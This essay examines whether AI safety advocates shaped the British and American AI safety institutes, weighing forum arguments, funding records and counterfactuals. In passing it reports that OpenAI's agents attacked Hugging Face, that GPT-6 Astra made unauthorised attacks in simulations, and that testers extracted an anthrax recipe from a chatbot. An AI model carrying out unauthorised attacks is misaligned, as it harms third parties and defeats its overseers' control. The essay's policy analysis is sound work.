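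Influence on an institute is best documented in Britain, even though the best-documented funding, about $127 million between 2019 and 2023, went to Washington. This is partly because the American grantees worked mostly on other things, such as export controls and Congress. Biden could also give the job to NIST, an existing agency, whereas British ministers needed outsiders. Britain also kept better records of who joined, which accounts for some of the difference.

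Most of what advocates contributed in Britain has lasted. The UK institute still works on loss of human control, and people who came from safety organisations still hold senior posts there. In the United States, the Trump administration soon dropped the wording on human control, but Christiano, who had joined to implement it, stayed on after it was dropped.

The Seoul commitments fared differently because no specialist staff were responsible for enforcing them. The text is unchanged, but Anthropic has moved away from the kind of promise it contains. This suggests that advocates' ideas lasted best where specialists inside an organisation kept working on them, or where someone more powerful wanted the same thing. But two institutes and one set of promises are weak evidence for a general rule. Most of the difference between the countries could instead be explained by the fact that Trump's officials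 objected to AI safety and Labour did not.

### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, started an argument in April 2026 about whether the safety community had made any difference. In it, Matthews recalls attending an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015 and coming away afraid that speculation about AI would distract the movement from poverty and animal welfare. He now works at Coefficient Giving and thinks he was badly wrong.

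Matthews wrote mainly about predictions. One reader, who admitted knowing little about the field and having doubted it for years, asked whether the community had changed anything. The reader suspected that things would have gone much the same way without the community. Another replied that the community's record of predicting AI's progress was reason enough to agree with Matthews, and that its effect on the risk was a separate debate.

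The sceptic's case has three main premises. The first is that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had long since spread fear of superintelligent machines. The second is that governments would have responded to the new models anyway. In Australia, the sceptic wrote, Good Ancestors had probably contributed something to the plan for an institute, but ministers mostly talked about deepfake pornography and jobs, so the decision "might have just happened anyway". The third is that companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, so they would have done much of the safety research themselves.

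The films are the weakest part of this. Everyone on the 2018 Lords committee could have seen *The Terminator*, and the committee still judged the real risks of AI to be mundane. Even if a film frightens a minister, officials can't learn from it how to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

The premise about governments has better support. The AI Council proposed testing, NIST already worked on AI risk, and the Lords had asked for a summit. This supports the view that governments would have created something, but not that it would have worked on the same problems. Australia is a poor case to generalise from, because by November 2025 its government had two years of foreign examples to follow. Its decision looked inevitable by then, but may have depended on a much less certain one in Britain in 2023. Ministers' speeches are also a poor guide to what an institute will do.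 When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute, he spoke mostly about crime and security, but its research on loss of control then grew.

The cases only partly fit the sceptic's view of commercial incentives. Companies were willing to accept a friendly tester, and Anthropic asked Congress to fund one. But no company had an obvious business reason to want a government checking whether its models could deceive their operators.

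The main reply came from a former researcher at Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate. The researcher thought effective altruism had "punched above its weight" on AI, and listed more and better-staffed institutes first among its achievements. The reply argued that much of the work had relied on people willing to take less pay or less glamorous jobs. It said that some of the work would not have happened without them, and that for the work that would have happened anyway, "happening earlier is still better".

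The cases most strongly support the claim that advocates made the institutes better staffed. Hogarth's recruits gave up large salaries, and he found ten of them in 11 weeks. It is plausible that advocates also led to more institutes, since other governments copied Britain, but the evidence that they caused the later ones gets weaker with each copy. Advocates did make Britain's institute happen earlier, but this is hard to show for any other country.

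The value of starting an institute earlier depends on what it does with the extra time. The British institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, which is a gain if the tests improved anything. But starting early can also lose goodwill. Leicht argued in 2024 that some advocates had hurt their own credibility by stressing AI-designed pathogens, because later studies suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risks. By 2026, British testers could get a chatbot to give them a recipe for anthrax. The warnings now look more premature than wrong, but Leicht's objection was that they were premature.

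Another participant complained that the two sides were talking past each other. Institutes, evaluators and training programmes are all steps towards a safer world, and the sceptic had asked whether they led to one and whether they would have happened anyway. The defender largely conceded this, writing that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That was a fair answer in the spring, but it became less satisfying in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and neither institute stopped them.

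### What each side is likely to notice

Suppose forty groups each send a government a proposal, and four of the proposals resemble something the government later does for unrelated reasons. Those four groups can sincerely report a success, and the other thirty-six will probably publish nothing about their proposals. Anyone who reads only the reports will conclude that advocacy works.

Claims about staffing have a similar problem. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving reports a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. About 60 percent named a programme or organisation funded by the grantmaker's team among the four main influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25 percent. This is good evidence that such programmes reach the people who end up in the field. But the survey left out people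 who attended a university group and then went into unrelated work, and it can't show how many respondents would have entered the field anyway. The essay also includes career stories from people the author chose because their work seemed important.

Some claims of success are little more than guesses. In 2023 a popular blogger's list of effective altruism's achievements included helping with Biden's executive order, with the caveat "probably, I have no secret knowledge". Readers complained that the list included small successes, such as online prediction markets, but left out the movement's part in getting OpenAI started.

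Other advocates have the opposite incentive, to hide their influence. The forum defender remarked that effective altruism has a "toxic brand" in many places, so it is sometimes best if nobody can trace a success to it. An OpenAI employee said in another online discussion that people working in Washington could not talk about their part in things like the executive order, and that others therefore undervalued it. Silence looks even more sensible after Collin Burns lost his job in four days, reportedly over his time at Anthropic. It is also convenient, because nobody can check influence that advocates keep secret. Hidden successes are a good reason to widen the range of estimates, but not to raise them by any particular amount.

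Investigative reporting tends to overrepresent cases where donors had influence, because a reporter who spends three months following a donor's money usually has a story only if they find influence. Politico's investigations found real grants, fellows and drafts, but readers could easily take the fellowships as a sign of unique power. In December 2023 Politico also reported that Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies were paying for congressional staff who worked on AI. When several sponsors fund staff in the same offices, the presence of one sponsor's fellow is weaker evidence that the sponsor got its way.

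Accounts of advocacy backfiring are also selective about their cases. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) blames the AI safety community for speeding up the technology it feared. Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, had met one of its founders at an event held by an institute for AI safety. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference months before they co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

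henryaj, a blogger who has been part of effective altruism for more than a decade, makes a similar case in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. The blogger points out that Christiano and Dario Amodei co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned models that only continued text into useful assistants. People from the movement also worked out early how predictably models improve with scale, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. The post does not mention the institutes. A company whose products many people use is easier to remember than a government office, and a story in which people cause what they feared is more striking than one in which they help staff a department.

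The political backlash is a harder case because it is part of the same history as the institutes. Leicht counts the failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, among its results, since the fight left opponents who knew each other and could organise quickly next time. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a congressman who had once been "freaked out" by frontier models, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop.

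Whether advocates are to blame for the backlash also depends on what would have happened without them. Large companies usually resist regulation, and these companies would have lobbied against rules on copyright or bias even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The backlash was also mostly against binding rules, while in June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to give the US institute a legal basis. Lieu was asking for evidence, which testing institutes exist to provide.

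### Counting influence the same way on both sides

Some critics hold that safety advocates caused the AI race but that governments would have founded their institutes without them. These beliefs are hard to combine because the evidence of influence is similar in both cases. The evidence that advocates influenced OpenAI is a conference, an open letter, a large grant and some shared staff, and the evidence that they influenced governments is meetings, open letters, grants and shared staff. Critics who think such links are enough to blame advocates for the race should also give them credit for the institutes.

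Landau-Taylor does not make this mistake. He thinks the community's members are "staffing key positions in the U.S. and British governments" and expects this to do harm, because a government convinced that AI is all-powerful will develop it for military use. American security agencies did take over part of the testing in 2026, but the government could see what Mythos did to software, so it hardly needed safety advocates to interest it in military uses of AI.

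The same demand applies to people who defend the community. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggested that if programmes to recruit safety researchers get credit for everything that followed, they must also take blame for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and have probably done more harm than good. Another replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must "count the benefits as broadly". The essay's author agreed, and doubted that the movement had sped AI up enough to deprive the world of much useful time. The author guessed that without the movement people would be facing the risks with less understanding and less time to prepare.

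The blogger who defended effective altruism in 2023 counted Anthropic and reinforcement learning from human feedback among its successes, while henryaj counts them among its harms. Both agree that the community had influence, but they disagree about whether the results were good.

Symmetry requires the same standard of evidence on both sides, but the effects can still differ in size. When DeepMind and OpenAI began, few people with money or talent took general AI seriously, and safety advocates were a large share of those who did. One enthusiast could make a great difference to a founder looking for a first investor. By 2023 people around the world were discussing AI, and ministers were also hearing from civil servants, companies and rival campaigners. Someone could reasonably believe that the safety community mattered greatly to the founders and only slightly to the ministers.

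The evidence also varies in quality from case to case. According to an account that henryaj quotes, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer to train one language model, while many of his colleagues at OpenAI were sceptical. This is better evidence than a shared conference, because it identifies people who might have decided differently. The nearest equivalent in government is Neil Lawrence's group, which gathered ideas for the British taskforce and thought about call centres. Both cases suggest that different people would have chosen differently, at least for a while.

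Including the companies also changes what "earlier" means. Suppose that without the community ChatGPT would have appeared two years later, in November 2024, and that Britain would then have taken 30 months to found an institute instead of 12. The institute would have opened in May 2027, 42 months later than it did. Of those months, 24 would come from the later arrival of the technology, so the community brought the institute forward by only 18 months relative to the models it has to test. A defender of the community who accepts blame for speeding up AI can't also claim all 42 months as a benefit.

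### From an institute to less risk

Even if everything in the table is right, advocates may not have made the world any safer. Nobody has measured how much the British institute lowers the chance of an AI disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that it lowers the chance of some disaster from 10 percent to 9.8 percent, and that advocates raised the chance of the institute being founded by 75 percentage points. Their contribution to safety is then 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.15 percentage points. If the institute has no effect on the chance of disaster, their contribution is zero, however much credit they deserve for founding it.

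*Have we already lost?* (2026), by someone who worked on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling, describes the community's plan, as it stood in 2024, for how testing would help. Companies would promise to stop if certain danger signs appeared, and tests would detect those signs. The time gained would go into making more powerful systems safe, with AI doing much of the research. Tests would also help build political support.

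Two years later, in the second part of *Have we already lost?*, the author was more pessimistic and judged that voluntary promises were unlikely to hold. Many companies' policies don't mention withdrawing a model, and even Anthropic's is much less strict than the original idea. Governments now have better tests than anyone expected in 2022, but the plan also needed someone to act on a bad result.

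Companies try to fix the flaws that British testers report, which probably makes misuse somewhat harder, though other flaws remain. It is less clear what happens after a bad result on loss of control. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra when the UK institute reported on the model's unauthorised attacks in simulations. In Washington, the US institute's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to force Anthropic's models offline.

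An institute can even be a net loss if its staff would otherwise have done something more useful. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* lists jobs at public institutes among the comfortable options for people who worry about extinction but would rather not tell voters and lawmakers. This is a serious objection to treating staff numbers as an achievement. But people can work at an institute and still reach lawmakers, as when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs the conclusion of the UK institute directors' letter about human control. He would have had less reason to read out the same letter from a campaigner.
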